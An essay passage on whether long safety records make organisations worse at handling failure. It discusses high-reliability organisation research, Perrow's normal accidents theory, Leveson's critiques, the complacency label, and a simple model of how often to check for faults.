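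### Organisations that seem to stay alert

If success always had this effect, organisations with excellent records should be the least prepared. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying some that seemed to be exceptions. Karl Weick soon joined them, Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, they did fieldwork in American air traffic control, on the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and at Pacific Gas and Electric, a power company whose grid included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) wrote in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that earlier studies had generally concluded that most organisations doing such work would "fail spectacularly at some point".

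La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini described people who knew almost everything technical about their work and yet "fear being lulled into supposing they have prepared for every contingency". These people had good records and worried that the records would make them complacent. In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld listed five habits of organisations like theirs, each of which would counter part of the argument about success.

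| Habit | What people do | What it would counter |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small errors as signs of larger trouble | The belief that failure is implausible |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look for more than one explanation | Misread signs |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of what is happening at the front line | Late detection |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise recovering from errors | Lapsed skills and procedures |
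| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most decide, whatever their rank | Warnings that never reach a decision |

Carrier crews also do varied work. According to an article published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), a carrier organises its units differently for a humanitarian mission, a search and rescue or night flying practice, and even the lowest-ranking people aboard Navy ships make decisions. Like the pilots who had practised with varied failures, carrier crews might therefore be better prepared for an unfamiliar emergency than people who repeat one routine.

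### Perrow, Sagan and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from Three Mile Island. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can readily understand, with tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly spreads to others. Operators of such systems have too little time and understanding to stop a small fault from growing. If Perrow is right, these accidents will happen whatever an industry's safety record.

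Perrow also distrusted backup equipment, because it adds complexity and encourages people to take risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of *Challenger*, whose joints had a second O-ring in case the first failed. Decision-makers were convinced by this backup that the shuttle would survive a cold launch, but the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. This kind of overconfidence comes from the design and can arise without a history of success.

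The political scientist Scott Sagan collected alarming near misses in the handling of nuclear weapons. Nobody had detonated a nuclear weapon by accident in more than 60 years, but a record like that can include many spurious successes. Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses can be read as repeated luck or as evidence that the system has enough protection to survive its mistakes. They also fault Perrow's theory for ranking nuclear weapons and airliners among the systems most prone to accidents, and mining, which has historically been very dangerous, much lower.

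Leveson objects to how the Berkeley research defined and chose its examples. Roberts had counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically on the order of tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that a hazardous operation could arguably fail at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with a fatal accident every day would meet Roberts's definition. They would compare accident rates instead, and say the rate for aircraft carrier landings is relatively high.

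They also argue that these organisations had an easier task than they appeared to. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flights in bad weather and landing aircraft safely was the top priority. The space shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 components in its most critical category, and NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. Managers told to put safety first would still not have known which of those problems to fix.

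A further weakness is that the Berkeley group chose organisations that had not failed, the reverse of the selection problem in accident investigations, which cover organisations that did. To show that a preoccupation with failure prevents accidents, researchers would also have to look for it in organisations with many accidents, where they might find just as much of it. This preoccupation also depends on information. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* lists access to information as an obstacle to it, and OpenAI's incident leaders, for example, could not worry about a message board they had never heard of.

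The Berkeley cases show that people can remain afraid of a catastrophe after years without one, but they show much less about people who have had no practice for years. Carrier crews land aircraft all the time, and air traffic controllers constantly separate planes that are getting too close, so both groups regularly correct small problems before they grow. By contrast, the operators of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had never used their isolation condenser. A nuclear plant such as Diablo Canyon is the closest comparison among the organisations the Berkeley group studied, but a single plant with a good record cannot settle the question.

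### Whether complacency explains anything

When people do relax, investigators often call it complacency. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected that such words rename what happened without explaining it. An investigator might conclude that an operator missed a signal because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed signal. Nothing could prove such an explanation wrong, and it leaves out what the operator was attending to instead and why that seemed reasonable at the time.

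"Success-induced unpreparedness" could become the same kind of label. If we treat every slow response after a quiet period as an example, and attribute every fast one to an unusually alert organisation, no accident could be evidence against the idea.

Defenders of the concept reply that researchers can measure monitoring before anything fails. The laboratory experiments did this by recording where people looked and which faults they caught. But to call someone complacent, researchers also need to know how much checking the risk warrants, which a simple model can supply. Suppose each check costs c, faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, and a fault costs h for every hour it goes unnoticed. With a check every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is

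c/T + λhT/2

This is lowest when

T = √(2c/λh)

Suppose a check takes one minute of work, faults occur on average once every 1,000 hours, and each hour a fault goes unnoticed is as bad as losing 2,000 minutes of work. The operator should then check once an hour. If the machine improves until faults are 100 times rarer, the best interval becomes ten hours. An operator who switches from hourly checks to one every ten hours has adjusted correctly, even if a fault later goes unnoticed for nine hours and an inquiry calls it complacency. An operator who checks only every 40 hours is complacent by this standard, and a researcher could establish that without waiting for a fault.

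The model requires the true fault rate, which people don't know for a system that has hardly ever failed. Two engineers with the same clean record could therefore defend quite different intervals. But each would have written down a number beforehand, so later faults could prove one of them wrong.

Unpreparedness is easier to measure in advance than complacency, because it doesn't require judging how worried people should be. An auditor can find out whether a procedure exists, when staff last used it and how long they take to recover in an unannounced drill. Without hindsight, AWS could have learned in 2016 that it had not fully restarted S3's index in its larger regions for years.

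### The version of the argument that survives

There is little direct evidence for the broad claim that a long run of success by itself makes an organisation worse at responding to failure. The launch study concerns how often rockets fail rather than how well organisations respond, and it may suffer from a statistical bias. The drug study shows attention to safety fading, but this could have several causes. The Berkeley researchers found people who kept worrying despite their good records.

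A narrower claim fits this evidence better. When people learn to handle a certain kind of failure mainly by experiencing it, a long period without that failure weakens their response unless they practise in some other way. A carrier crew gets practice from daily work, and a reactor crew may get it from a good simulator. An organisation may fail to provide such practice because it is overconfident, or simply because it wants to save money.

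The narrower claim is falsifiable, which also answers Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint. If it is right, then among organisations with equally long clean records, those that rehearse a failure realistically should recover from it faster. The length of the record should make little difference among organisations that rehearse equally well. If longer records still went with slower recovery in that group, even for equally difficult failures, the broad claim would be worth reconsidering.
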